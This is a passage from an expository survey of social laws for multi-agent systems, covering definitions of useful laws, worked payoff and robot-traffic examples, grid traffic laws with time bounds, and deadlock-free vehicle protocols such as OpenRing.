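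Shoham and Tennenholtz's definition implies some safety, though it has no separate safety condition. If a robot that has collided can never move again, any plan that is sure to reach the next office must avoid collisions on the way. So if all the robots always follow such plans, none collide. But two robots without errands could still lawfully wander into each other. The definition also doesn't cover harm that leaves every focal state reachable, such as scratches on the office doors. For their own traffic laws, Shoham and Tennenholtz add the requirement that no robots collide.

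The definition also leaves open how long a plan takes and how hard it is to find. A robot gains little from a plan that exists in theory if it would need a year to compute it. Moses and Tennenholtz therefore distinguish four things a designer might want from a law:

- Each agent has a plan that guarantees each of its goals.
- These plans exist and are efficient, meaning that they do not take too many steps.
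- These plans exist and an agent can compute them in a reasonable time.
- The plans are efficient and an agent can compute them in a reasonable time.

They call a system *social* if it meets the last and strictest of these conditions. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's limit on the number of steps makes plans efficient in this sense, but it doesn't make them easy to find. When every robot on a ring must keep moving clockwise, each has only one lawful plan, so it doesn't have to search for one.

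### Prohibiting actions and prohibiting whole plans

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give two versions of their definition, with the same conditions on safety and liveness goals but different kinds of prohibition. In the more concrete version, a law prohibits actions in particular states, while in the more abstract one it prohibits whole *strategies*, the game-theory term for complete plans of behaviour.

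A law on strategies can be more selective than a law on actions. Suppose a robot chooses the left or right side of a corridor at two successive steps, and the designer wants to let it use either side but not switch. A law on strategies can permit "left, left" and "right, right" and prohibit "left, right" and "right, left". A law on actions can't do this if the robot's state records only the time, because permitting both sides at both steps also permits switching. The state also has to record the robot's first choice. The law can then, for example, prohibit moving right in the state "second step, was on the left".

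### A guaranteed payoff instead of a goal

Reaching a goal is often a matter of degree. Moses and Tennenholtz mention an agent that wants to get to the airport and would rather get a ride from someone than take the bus. Both trips achieve the goal, but a designer can assign them different payoffs.

In the payoff version of the model, all agents choose from the same set of strategies, and each goal has its own payoff function with values between 0 and 1. The designer sets a threshold ε and looks for a smaller set of strategies to permit. For every goal, this set must contain a strategy that gives an agent with that goal at least ε, whatever permitted strategies the other agents choose. If an agent gets 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for missing it, setting ε = 1 is the same as requiring that the agent can guarantee reaching the goal.

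Tennenholtz uses a similar definition for two agents that meet once. Each has a single payoff function, which can take any value, and the law may restrict the two agents differently. A law is useful if each agent has a permitted strategy that yields a payoff of at least *t* whichever permitted strategy the other agent uses.

Suppose two delivery robots can each drive fast or slowly, and the payoff is the number of parcels a robot delivers in an hour:

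| | Other robot slow | Other robot fast |
|---|---|---|
| This robot slow | 3 | 1 |
| This robot fast | 5 | 0 (collision) |

Without a law, a robot can be sure of one parcel by driving slowly, while driving fast could leave it with none. If the designer prohibits driving fast, each robot can be sure of three. With a threshold of one parcel, the empty law is useful, even though it allows both robots to drive fast and collide. With a threshold of three, a law has to prohibit driving fast to be useful, and with a threshold of four, no law is useful.

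A designer could also require one robot to drive fast and the other to drive slowly, which would guarantee five parcels to the fast robot and one to the slow robot. The total is the same as when both drive slowly, but the law fails a threshold of three because of the slow robot. Tennenholtz notes that a designer could set a different threshold for each agent. Thresholds of five and one would make this law useful, so the designer has to decide how much each robot's owner deserves before judging whether the law is useful.

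In Tennenholtz's model, a useful law exists exactly when some pair of strategies gives both agents at least *t*. If such a pair exists, a law that permits only that pair is useful. Conversely, if a law is useful, each agent has a permitted strategy that gives it at least *t* whatever permitted strategy the other chooses, so both agents get at least *t* when they both follow these strategies. A convention, which leaves each agent one strategy, can therefore guarantee any threshold that a less restrictive law can.

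Tennenholtz argues that looser laws are worth considering because they can give agents less reason to disobey. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prefer looser laws because agents may later acquire new goals or abilities. Both reasons for leaving agents a choice have to come from outside the definition of usefulness. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz treat usefulness as a condition that every acceptable law must meet, and use other criteria to choose among the laws that meet it.

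### Safety alone

Shi and Naumov describe three factories that discharge the same pollutant into a river. Each factory has to discharge once every three days. The river can absorb the waste of two factories in a day, but if all three discharge on the same day, the fish die.

In their model, each agent chooses one action, and the designer lists the prohibited outcomes. A law is a set of prohibited actions, and it is useful if no outcome on the list can occur when everyone obeys. They prove that a law is useful exactly when every prohibited outcome involves at least one prohibited action. The river example has three prohibited outcomes, one for each day on which all the factories might discharge together. A law is therefore useful if, for each day, it prohibits at least one factory from discharging.

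Shi and Naumov take the word "useful" from Shoham and Tennenholtz, whose definition leaves out safety. Shi and Naumov's definition covers only safety and does not require that agents can reach their goals. A law that prohibits every action is therefore useful in their sense, even though no factory could discharge at all under it.

Such laws are common. With nine actions, one for each factory and day, there are 2^9 = 512 possible laws. A useful law must prohibit at least one of the three factories from discharging each day. This allows seven choices per day, so 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 laws are useful. Of these, 169 leave at least one factory without a day on which it may discharge. Adding the liveness goal that each factory can discharge once in three days would exclude those 169 and leave 174.

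Shi and Naumov acknowledge that in some games, no useful law permits any action. In their example, two agents each choose heads or tails, and the outcome is bad if they choose the same side. Their laws apply to all agents alike, so if a law permits either side, both agents may choose it. The only useful law therefore prohibits both sides. They suggest treating "agent 1 chooses heads" and "agent 2 chooses heads" as different actions, so that a law can assign a different side to each agent. They also expect the problem to be uncommon in practice, because agents usually have a default action that avoids the bad outcomes.

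### Nine laws for one small game

The definitions can give different results even for very small systems. In Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's game with the plans *a* and *b*, the result is bad if agent 1 follows *b* and agent 2 follows *a*. Otherwise, both agents reach their goals.

A law can allow each of the two agents both plans, only *a*, only *b* or neither, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible laws. Nine of them leave each agent at least one plan. Whether these nine are useful depends on why the bad result is bad. It may break a safety goal, as a collision would, or it may only keep the agents from reaching their goals.

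| Agent 1 may follow | Agent 2 may follow | Useful if the bad result breaks a safety goal | Useful if the agents only miss their goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* or *b* | *a* or *b* | no | yes |
| *a* | *a* or *b* | yes | yes |
| *a* or *b* | *b* | yes | yes |
| *a* | *a* | yes | yes |
| *a* | *b* | yes | yes |
| *b* | *b* | yes | yes |
| *b* | *a* or *b* | no | no |
| *a* or *b* | *a* | no | no |
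| *b* | *a* | no | no |

If the bad result breaks a safety goal, a useful law must make it impossible, and five of the nine laws do. Two of these five need only a single prohibition. One forbids agent 1 from choosing *b*, and the other forbids agent 2 from choosing *a*. Each agent would presumably prefer the law that restricts the other. Both laws meet all the goals, so the designer can't choose between them on usefulness alone.

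If the bad result means only that the agents miss their goals, even the empty law is useful, because agent 1 can still rely on *a* and agent 2 on *b*. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz treat the empty law as useful on this reading, although they call the bad result a "forbidden state".

A designer who describes a collision only as a failure to arrive may conclude that no law is necessary. That conclusion is reasonable if all the agents choose their plans carefully. If some agents might plan carelessly, or if a collision also harms people who are not agents in the model, the designer should add a safety goal that rules out collisions.

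### Why a stricter law can be worse

Suppose two robots have to cross a bridge from opposite ends, but it has room for only one. Without a law, neither can be sure of crossing, because the other may drive onto the bridge at any moment. If the designer prohibits robot 1 from entering the bridge, robot 2 can guarantee its crossing, but robot 1 can no longer cross. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz remark that any agent would like a law that leaves it free and restricts everyone else completely, but such a law isn't useful, because it doesn't ensure that the others can reach their goals.

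Adding prohibitions can make a useful law useless, and adding still more can make it useful again. This happens in the game with nine laws if nothing worse happens in the bad case than the agents missing their goals. The empty law is then useful. If the designer prohibits agent 1 from following *a*, agent 1 has only *b*, which fails if agent 2 follows *a*, so the law is useless. If the designer also prohibits agent 2 from following *a*, both agents have to follow *b* and both reach their goals.

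In mathematical terms, usefulness is not *monotone*: making a law stricter doesn't always push the answer in the same direction. Its parts behave more simply:

- A safety goal that holds under a law still holds if the designer prohibits more, because the stricter law adds no new behaviour.
- A plan that guarantees an agent's liveness goal still does so if the designer places more prohibitions on other agents, because it has less behaviour to cope with.
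- A further prohibition on the agent itself may make that plan unlawful, and the agent may have no other plan that works.

Shi and Naumov test only safety, so their version of usefulness is monotone. They note that removing prohibitions from a law that isn't useful can never make it useful. In their model, a designer can start by prohibiting everything and then remove prohibitions as long as the law stays safe. Once agents also have liveness goals, the designer can't start this way because a law that prohibits everything is no longer useful, and a stricter version of a useful law may not work.

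The effects are harder to separate when all agents share one law, as in Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, because every prohibition restricts both the agent that is planning and the agents it has to plan around.

### What "regardless of the others" covers

Under Shoham and Tennenholtz's formal definition, a plan must work whatever lawful actions other agents take. An execution contains only results possible while the law is in force, so it leaves out collisions that only an unlawful move could cause. Their introduction to the definition says that a plan must work "no matter what actions are taken by other agents", which, read literally, would include unlawful actions. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz state the restriction more explicitly, requiring safety goals to hold "regardless of the law-abiding strategies chosen by the agents".

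An agent can rely on the guarantee without knowing the other agents' goals, as long as they obey the law. In Moses and Tennenholtz's model, it also doesn't need to know which of the possible states they start in. For more than two agents, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz treat all the others as one group that may choose any combination of lawful plans. In a warehouse with fifty robots, a robot's plan has to work even if the other 49 coordinate their lawful plans to obstruct it.

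The definition of a useful law guarantees nothing if an agent disobeys, although some useful laws offer more protection than others in that case. In the game with nine laws, suppose both agents must follow *b*. If agent 2 disobeys and follows *a*, the result is bad, and agent 1 had no lawful way to prevent it. Now suppose agent 1 must follow *a* and agent 2 must follow *b*. If only one agent disobeys, both still reach their goals, and the bad result occurs only if both disobey. The two laws are equally strict and equally useful, but the first depends much more on compliance.

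The choice of plan can matter too. Suppose the law prohibits only agent 1 from following *b*. Agent 2 can then guarantee its goal with either plan, but *a* relies on agent 1 obeying the law, while *b* works even if agent 1 breaks it. A cautious agent 2 would choose *b*, although both plans meet the definition. This difference matters in practice because, as *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* points out, an agent might do better by breaking a law that everyone else obeys.

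### Is the guarantee too demanding?

A law reduces the number of ways other agents can behave. But if an agent's plan has to work against all lawful behaviour, it must still handle the worst case the law allows, even if that case is very unlikely.

This caution can lower an agent's average result. In the delivery robot example, suppose there is no law and the other robot drives slowly 99 percent of the time. Driving fast then brings an average of 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 0 = 4.95 parcels an hour, while driving slowly brings 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98. A robot that looks only at the worst case drives slowly anyway. Tennenholtz acknowledges that this way of making decisions may at first look questionable.

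He defends it with the example of robots whose programmers work for different clients. A contract lists the tasks a robot must complete, and the payment depends on how many the robot can guarantee. A programmer signing such a contract must decide how much to promise based on the worst case. This argument is strongest when a single failure is very costly. A company that fulfils thousands of contracts, and can afford to compensate clients for the few it misses, has more reason to care about the average.

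With the guarantee, agents also don't have to predict one another's behaviour. The figure of 99 percent would have to be based on evidence, and a robot that has just entered a building full of other people's robots has no record of how they behave. Even if it had one, their owners might change the programs the next day. Tennenholtz notes that his definition suits agents that know only their own payoffs. To find its worst case, a robot needs to know what the others may do, but not their goals. It also only has to rank the possible outcomes, so nobody needs to decide how many parcels would make up for a collision.

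The designer benefits in the same way. Shoham and Tennenholtz observe that one can show the value of keeping to the right without simulating how agents plan their routes. If the law had to work only for likely routes, the designer would first have to find out which routes were likely, and might have to revise the law whenever the robots' errands changed.

Shi and Naumov object to usefulness for a different reason. A useful law has to prevent every prohibited outcome by itself, so the criterion leaves out what agents could achieve by talking to one another. Even without a law, the three factories could agree on a schedule that kept the fish alive and change it when their production changed. But Shi and Naumov also note that the factories may have conflicting interests or no way to communicate. They then study looser laws that leave room for agreement while ensuring that someone is responsible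 if the fish die.

How much a designer should demand of a law depends on what the agents can know about one another. Fernandez and colleagues guarantee each agent a certain share of what it could earn alone, but only if every agent follows the plan that would be best for it if it were alone. This assumption is hard to justify if the other robots in a building belong to strangers and run unknown programs. A guarantee that holds whatever the law permits the others to do is then safer.

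## Traffic laws for robots on a grid, and for road vehicles

For several traffic laws on a grid, Shoham and Tennenholtz calculate the time within which a robot can be sure of arriving, whatever the other robots lawfully do. All of these laws prevent collisions and let every robot reach every cell, but they differ greatly in how long a trip takes and how much choice each robot has.

The grid has *n* rows and *n* columns, where *n* is even, and holds *m* robots, where *m* < *n*. The rows and columns could be the aisles of a supermarket or a warehouse. At each step, a robot either stays in its cell or moves to a neighbouring one, and two robots collide if they are in the same cell. A move takes one unit of time and one unit of energy, or *c* units of each if the robot was standing still, where *c* > 1. Standing still takes time but no energy. Robots receive target cells at random times and have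 to reach them but not stay there.

### One path through every cell

Under Traffic Law 1, all robots keep moving along one closed path through the whole grid. Count the rows from the bottom and the columns from the left. A robot moves right in odd rows and left in even rows, except that it moves down at the left end of an even row and in the second-last cell of an odd row. In the last column it moves up. On a 4 by 4 grid, a robot that starts in the bottom left corner passes through the cells in this order:

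| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Row 3 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| Row 2 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The rule as printed needs an exception in two cells, where it would send the robot off the grid. In cell 3, the second-last cell of an odd row, the robot has to move right instead of down. In cell 7, at the top of the last column, it has to turn left instead of moving up.

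At every step, all robots advance by one number, so robots that start in different cells never share a cell. They need no sensors, and the law would work even with a robot in every cell. However, *n* must be even. On a grid coloured like a chessboard, each move changes the colour, so a closed path through every cell needs equal numbers of cells of each colour, which is impossible if the total is odd.

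A robot reaches any target within *n*² − 1 steps, which is 15 on the small grid and 9,999 on a 100-by-100 grid. The worst case is a target just behind the robot. For example, a robot in cell 16 must travel 15 steps to reach cell 15, right beside it. The robot's programmer also has nothing to plan under this law.

To do better, Shoham and Tennenholtz let each robot sense others in the eight cells around it. If the robots were numbered and took turns moving to a free neighbouring cell, a trip would take about *m* times as long as it would for a robot alone, robots could still block one another, and the numbering would have to change whenever a robot joined. Everyday rules such as giving way to the right soon lead to deadlocks.

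### One-way lanes around blocks

Traffic Law 2 places a coarse grid of lanes over the original one. The lanes enclose blocks of 2*m* by 2*m* cells, much as streets enclose city blocks. Robots make most of each trip on the lanes and enter a block only when their target is inside it. On the lanes, they follow these rules:

- Lanes are one-way. Odd rows of the coarse grid run right and even rows left, while odd columns run down and even columns up.
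- At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column goes first.
- A robot may switch between rows and columns at most *k* times before it enters a block, where *k* is a small constant.
- A robot may stop only if the robot in front has stopped or if another rule tells it to.

Because lanes are one-way, robots can enter a junction from only two cells, one on the row and one on the column. These two cells touch diagonally, so a robot that senses only its immediate neighbours can tell whether another is already waiting.

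The rules are stricter inside a block. A robot enters at the left end of the lowest row and moves right toward the cell at the other end, *x*. When it reaches *x* or finds another robot directly in front of it, it stops and waits for 2*n* + *ckm* time units, roughly as long as any other robot needs to cross the whole grid, including restarts. It then continues to *x* if it isn't there yet. From *x*, it must get to a cell *g* at the upper left in exactly 4*m* − 2 steps. This is the distance between the two cells, so every step must be up or left. The robot chooses a path that passes through its target, and from *g* it leaves the block by a fixed route.

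This is also why robots can't collide on their way to *g*. Each step brings a robot exactly one cell closer to *g*, and robots leave *x* at different times. A robot that left three steps before another is always three cells closer, so the two can't be in the same cell, whichever paths they choose.

Shoham and Tennenholtz state that, under Traffic Law 2, a robot that would need *t* steps if it were alone has a plan that completes its trip in *t* + 2*n* + o(*n*) time, provided *m* is at most a constant times √*n*. The o(*n*) term becomes negligible compared with *n* as the grid grows. The main delay is the wait in the block. The rest comes from restarts, detours along one-way lanes and the fixed path through the block. This remaining delay grows only like √*n*, because a robot waits at most *k* times for each other robot on the lanes, and the lengths of the blocks and detours are proportional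 to *m*.

The energy bound is *t* + o(*t*), provided that *m* is small compared with *t*. Waiting uses no energy, and a robot can switch off its engine and sensors during the long wait. The other robots therefore add almost nothing to the energy a robot needs to reach a distant target, although a trip of *n* steps takes up to about three times as long.

### Cheaper restarts, different speeds and more robots

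If restarting adds little time, for example *c* = 1.5, the long wait in the block wastes more time than it saves. Traffic Law 3 is Traffic Law 2 without this wait. A trip then takes about *ct* time, as if the robot had to stop before every move. If we ignore the smaller terms, this is faster than Traffic Law 2 whenever (*c* − 1)*t* is less than 2*n*. No direct trip takes more than 2*n* − 2 steps, so Traffic Law 3 is faster for all trips if *c* is at most 2. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that building robots that accelerate quickly and cheaply may matter more than giving them a sophisticated way to communicate.

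Traffic Law 4 adapts the earlier law to robots that run best at different speeds by reserving separate lanes for *s* speeds. If the robots' best speeds range from 1 to 5 cells per time unit and *s* = 4, a robot can travel within 1 cell per time unit of its best speed, except in o(*n*) cells. The number of these cells grows with *s*, so fewer speeds can be better on a small grid.

Traffic Law 5 is for larger fleets, where *m* may grow in proportion to *n*. It treats the whole grid as a single block. Here *x* is the second-last cell of the bottom row and *g* is the top left corner. From *x*, a robot moves only up or left, without using the top row, until it reaches *g*. It then follows the top row to the right, goes down the last column and returns to *x*. The robots start in the bottom row, and on the first lap they may not enter that row again after leaving *x*, so that they don't block robots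 still moving towards *x*.

One lap takes 4*n* − 4 steps. On the 4 by 4 grid, that is 12 steps, compared with 16 under Traffic Law 1, and a robot can choose among six paths from *x* to *g*. Robots never stop or need sensors, so *c* hardly matters.

Shoham and Tennenholtz give a bound of 4*n* time units for each goal. This is correct for a robot that knows its goal when it leaves *x*, but a robot that receives one in the middle of a lap may need longer. Suppose *n* = 100 and a robot has just reached the bottom left corner when it receives a target in the second column, one row below the top. It can't move right until it reaches *g*, so it has to finish the lap and start another, which takes 493 steps in total. Because of the same restriction, a robot with several errands can visit two cells inside the grid on the same path from *x* to *g* only if the second is neither lower nor further right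 than the first.

### The bounds on a grid of 100 by 100

For a trip of 100 steps, with *c* = 2, the bounds are:

| Traffic Law | Number of robots | Sensing | Time bound | Time for this trip | What a robot can choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to one per cell | none | order *n*² | up to 9,999 | nothing |
| 2 | order √*n*, here 10 | neighbouring cells | *t* + 2*n* + o(*n*) | 300 plus smaller terms | order of errands, lanes, path inside a block |
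| 3 | order √*n*, here 10 | neighbouring cells | about *ct* | 200 plus smaller terms | the same |
| 5 | order *n*, here up to 99 | none | 4*n* | 400 | path from *x* to *g* |

At this size, the smaller terms are large enough that a designer who compared only the leading terms would choose the slower law. With ten robots and *k* = 3, the wait under Traffic Law 2 is 2*n* + *ckm* = 200 + 60 = 260 time units. The blocks are 20 cells wide, so the robot may travel 19 steps along the lowest row and up to 38 more from *x* before it reaches its target. With detours on the lanes, the trip can easily take more than 400 time units, which is longer than under Traffic Law 5 with almost ten times as many robots.

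A robot still uses much less energy under Traffic Law 2. If it waits three times for each of the other nine robots, it restarts 27 times on the lanes, and each restart uses one extra unit of energy when *c* = 2. Under Traffic Law 5, the robot may use 400 units because it never stops moving.

The waiting matters most on short trips. Under Traffic Law 2, a robot takes about 210 time units to reach a target ten steps away, again leaving out the smaller terms, because it must complete the long wait however close the target is. All these laws also make idle robots keep moving. Shoham and Tennenholtz suggest letting them rest if each cell has room for two robots.

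Fitoussi and Tennenholtz later asked how few prohibitions such a grid needs. Finding a law can be much harder for an arbitrary road network, which lacks the grid's regular layout.

### A protocol for cars that cannot stop at once

Unlike a robot on the grid, a car can't stop between any two steps. In the model in *Rules of the Road*, a car travels at up to three cells per step and can change its speed by only one per step, so a car at full speed needs three more cells to stop. A car can therefore avoid a collision in the current step and still be going too fast to avoid one in the next.

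The protocol therefore gives every car a *backup plan*, which is to brake as hard as possible and go straight until it stops. A car may take an action only if the action causes no collision and leaves every car, including itself, able to carry out its backup plan safely. Safety follows by induction. If all backup plans are safe at the start, each car is permitted at least to brake. After any permitted actions, all backup plans are still safe, so the same argument applies to the next step.

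Within each step, the cars decide in turn. On each side of a road, cars in front decide before those behind, so each car responds mainly to the cars ahead. A car first picks its preferred action using ten ranked criteria, with safety and traffic rules above progress. It may then need permission, because a lane change can conflict with the plans of cars beside or behind it.

The cars settle such conflicts with tokens. A car gains a token in each step in which it makes no progress and loses all its tokens when it makes progress. The car with the most tokens wins, and a car that has received a request and loses must brake. The cars break ties by ID number, so they can all still follow the same law.

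The proofs in *Rules of the Road* assume that all cars are of the same type and follow the protocol, and that each knows the state and intentions of every car close enough to matter. They also assume that messages never fail, that roads have at most two lanes in each direction, and that there are no pedestrians or cyclists. Every junction must have traffic lights that prevent conflicts between crossing streams and stay red long enough for waiting cars to change lanes.

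The proof of liveness also requires sparse traffic. If the smallest loop of streets has *M* cells outside junctions, the entire network must have fewer than *M* − 1 cars. If that loop has 40 cells, the proof covers at most 38 cars, even in a city with thousands of streets, because all the cars might gather in that loop. Traffic Law 2 avoids this problem because any loop of its lanes goes around at least one block and so has at least 8*m* cells, too many for *m* robots to fill.

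The simulations used a straight road and two maps of city blocks, one small and one large, with 100 runs of 250 steps on each. There were no collisions or deadlocks, even though there were more cars than the liveness proof allows. On average, 77 percent of cars reached their destinations on the straight road, 36 percent on the small city map and 43 percent on the large one. These figures don't contradict the proof, because it sets no time limit for arrival and new cars kept entering during the runs. But they are weak evidence of liveness, because cars that hadn't arrived when a run ended might have arrived later or waited forever.

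### Keeping one place free on every loop

Restricting which vehicles may enter a loop is a better way to prevent deadlocks there than limiting the number of vehicles in the whole network. *OpenRing* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for automated vehicles on factory and warehouse floors. The floor consists of one-way segments between crossings, and each segment has room for at least two waiting vehicles. Suppose four segments surround a block and each is full with two vehicles. If the front vehicle in each segment needs to enter the next segment around the block, all eight are stuck. With seven vehicles, one place is free, and the vehicles can move forward one after another.

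The main rule prohibits a vehicle from taking the last free place on such a ring. To apply it, a coordinator starts at the segment the vehicle is due to enter and checks where that segment's front vehicle is due to go next. If the next segment is also full, the coordinator checks its front vehicle too, and so on. The coordinator refuses the move only if the chain leads back to the segment where it started. Route changes must pass the same check, since a stationary vehicle can close a ring by changing its route.

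Outside this rule, any planning program may propose routes and the order in which vehicles pass each crossing. The order expires after a time limit, which was ten seconds in the main experiments. Without this limit, the vehicles at one crossing could wait for a vehicle that was waiting at another crossing for one of them, even though every segment had room.

Lin and colleagues prove that no ring of full segments can form, whatever the planner proposes and even if the planner fails completely. They also prove that traffic on the floor keeps making progress once disturbances, such as vehicles stopping for people, have ended. If no more vehicles enter, every vehicle on the floor eventually leaves.

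In simulations on eight floor plans, three existing planners produced deadlocks in 80 of 126 runs when vehicles had to keep strictly to the planned order. The same planners produced no deadlocks in 126 runs when used inside OpenRing. One run with up to 1,108 vehicles on the floor at once also had no deadlocks or collisions.

A comparison without any planner is closer to a pure traffic law. When vehicles entered any segment with room in order of arrival, all 36 runs on two smaller grids ended in deadlock. Adding the prohibition on closing a ring prevented deadlock in all 48 runs there. Without disturbances, the floors handled 43 vehicles a minute, compared with 49 when OpenRing also had a planner. The familiar rule of giving priority to vehicles already on a roundabout led to deadlock in every run on two of the curved floors, because a vehicle whose exit was full stayed on the roundabout and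 blocked the others.

The guarantee limits traffic flow. Lin and colleagues prove that if vehicles may stop at any time and must never get stuck inside a crossing, then under any rule a segment with *B* places and a travel time of *T* can carry at most *B*/*T* vehicles per unit of time. With two places and a travel time of ten seconds, the limit is twelve vehicles a minute.

OpenRing differs from a useful law in two ways. First, a vehicle at a crossing can't see the whole chain of full segments, so it depends on the coordinator to tell it whether it may enter. Second, the proof of progress applies only to the floor as a whole, so while new vehicles keep arriving, one vehicle could in principle wait indefinitely as others pass. Lin and colleagues note that limiting every vehicle's wait would require a fair rule for choosing which vehicle goes next.

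*Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that every goal is reached, but with a program that controls the whole fleet. AI coding agents wrote the program under human direction. It permits a movement only if all robots could still return afterwards to a set of reserved positions. From these positions, any robot can reach its goal while the others shift around like the tiles of a sliding puzzle. This rule resembles the backup plan in *Rules of the Road*, but it protects progress as well as safety.

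If the oldest goal remains unfinished for too long, the program carries out the return and serves that goal. Every goal is therefore completed in finite time unless someone withdraws or replaces it. In a simulated warehouse with 65 robots, the program completed 775 orders an hour, compared with 488 for the operator's own system.

### Shared rules without a coordinator

In *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026) prove safety and progress for robots that neither communicate nor follow a controller. Each robot keeps to its own path and changes only its speed. It estimates when it and each nearby robot will occupy the place where their paths cross. Two robots conflict if these periods overlap, for example if one would be there from second 4 to second 6 and the other from second 5 to second 7. The robot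 due to arrive first then tends to speed up and the other to slow down, until the periods no longer overlap.

Two robots due at exactly the same moment have no reason to choose different speeds. The designers therefore make this tie unstable. As the robots get closer, they respond more strongly to any difference in their arrival times. Even a tiny difference, perhaps caused by sensor noise or a slower motor, is then enough to settle which robot goes first, so the designers don't have to build one in.

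If every robot uses this rule, the robots always keep the required distance and all conflicts in a group end in finite time. But the theorem assumes that the robots can resolve their conflicts by changing speed, and it excludes paths that cross at very small angles. It therefore doesn't cover two robots that meet head-on in a corridor, which have to replan their paths. Keeping to the right handles this case, so the two rules would complement each other.

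For cars that broadcast their positions and speeds, *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) divides the responsibility for safety between each pair of neighbours. If the distance between two cars can safely shrink by four metres in the next step, each car may use up two of them. Both cars calculate these limits from the same broadcasts, and neither has to know what the other is about to do. However, the rule also forbids a safe combination in which one car uses three metres and the other uses one. Any social law that restricts each agent separately has this drawback, because it can't permit an action on the condition that another agent is cautious at the same moment.

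Rules for public roads must also work when cars come and go. *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (2026) studies cars that repeatedly plan a short distance ahead, and tests the method in simulation at a four-way junction. A new car can join without endangering the others if it has a workable plan and its initial safe area doesn't overlap with any other car's. The other cars don't need new programs, which is what Shoham and Tennenholtz wanted for their robots.

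### Good rules that do not mix

All these proofs assume that the vehicles follow the same rules. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, measure how much this matters in a small simulated warehouse. Each robot heads for its goal but stops if another robot is in certain cells near it. A robot's rule specifies which of eight nearby cells make it stop, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules.

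Only 38 of these rules work when all robots use the same one. Of these, 18 make a robot yield to the left, 16 to the right and 4 to both sides. Robots that yield to the left will eventually collide with robots that yield to the right, and even different rules for yielding to the same side often fail when mixed. The largest group of rules that robots can mix freely contains only five. If several companies each tested their robots only against identical copies, robots from different companies would probably be incompatible.

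The same problem can arise with brakes. In a line of cars with equal gaps and speeds, a car that brakes unusually hard may avoid hitting the car ahead but cause the car behind to hit it. Whether strong brakes are acceptable therefore depends on what the other cars can do.

Developers may not want to reveal their programs, so Li and colleagues propose that a regulator publish some reference vehicles instead of a complete set of rules. Passing a test against these vehicles isn't always enough, since two new designs may each work with them but not with each other. Whether this happens depends on which references are published. In the warehouse, one of the five compatible rules belongs to six different groups, so developers who see only that rule can't know which group to join. Publishing a well-chosen second rule leaves only the group of five, and any two rules that work with both references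 then also work with each other.

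## How social laws differ from central control and from negotiation

In OpenRing, a coordinator tells each vehicle whether it may enter the next segment. Robots under Traffic Law 1 need no messages, because the designer has settled every move in advance. Many other ways of coordinating agents lie between these two, and they differ mainly in who decides and when.

### Four ways to manage a crossing

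Suppose two robots approach a crossing where only one can pass at a time. A *central controller* would plan every robot's movements in the building and send each robot its next move. A *supervisor* would let the robots choose their own moves but block any move that would lead to a collision. With *negotiation*, the two robots would detect the conflict and agree on which goes first. Under a *social law*, they would follow a rule the designer had set in advance, for example that robots in the east–west corridor give way to robots in the north–south corridor.

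| | Central controller | Supervisor | Negotiation | Social law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses a robot's move | the controller | the robot, among the moves not blocked | the robots in conflict, together | the robot, among the lawful moves |
| When conflicts are settled | at every step | just before a dangerous move | when a conflict arises | before the robots start |
| Information used | states and goals of all robots | everything observed so far | what the robots tell one another | for the designer, all possible situations; for a robot, its own state and the law |
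| Messages while running | reports and orders | reports and permissions | offers and replies | none, if robots can sense what the law refers to |
| A robot joins or leaves | the controller changes its plan | the designer extends or shrinks the supervisor's model | a newcomer needs the common protocol | a newcomer needs the law; the others change nothing if the law still fits |
| One part fails | without the controller, all robots stop | without the supervisor, robots stop or move unprotected | a silent robot holds up its partners | a faulty robot endangers those near it; a faulty law affects all |

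Moses and Tennenholtz point out that central control requires dramatically more communication, synchronization and processing as the number of agents and tasks grows. The whole system also depends on the central controller and its communication lines. A social law works without a central controller, but a mistake in the law affects every agent. For example, a rule that drivers must wait until there are no cars to their right could cause a deadlock at any junction in the city.

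### The argument for a law, premise by premise

The case for social laws starts from the premise that no one person programs all the agents. A central controller is still possible under that premise. Pilots from many airlines, for example, follow instructions from the same control tower. The premise also makes it harder to assume that the agents will obey. Minsky and Ungureanu, in *Law-Governed Interaction*, start from much the same situation, a system whose parts come from different organisations. They conclude that somebody has to enforce the rules, because the members have little reason to trust one another to follow them.

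Another premise is that the set of agents changes. A law that mentions only "a robot coming from the north" needs no revision when a new robot arrives. But some laws depend on the number of robots. Traffic Law 2, for example, uses it to set the size of the blocks, so the designer has to decide in advance the maximum number of robots on the grid.

Shoham and Tennenholtz also assume that, without advance constraints, conflicts would overwhelm a central arbiter. Whether they would depends on how many requests the agents send and how quickly the arbiter can process them. Minsky and Ungureanu estimate that a coordinator needs about two milliseconds per message, so it can handle 500 messages a second. It could easily serve a hundred robots that each send one request a second, but if each sent ten, the total would be twice its capacity. Faster computers raise the limit, and in simulation OpenRing's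 coordinator handled more than a thousand vehicles, so the assumption is weaker for a modern warehouse than it was for a building full of robots around 1990.

The last premise is that designers have more computing time than agents have while acting. Designers also have less information. A controller has to deal only with the situation that has arisen, whereas a law has to work in every situation that lawful behaviour can produce. Sun and Robaldo describe a similar trade-off in *Norm Creation in Proposition Control Games*: off-line design leaves agents fewer decisions at run time, while on-line coordination may be more flexible and cope better with unanticipated events.

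Together, these premises support having some law, but they don't show that a law should replace the other arrangements.

### Supervisory control

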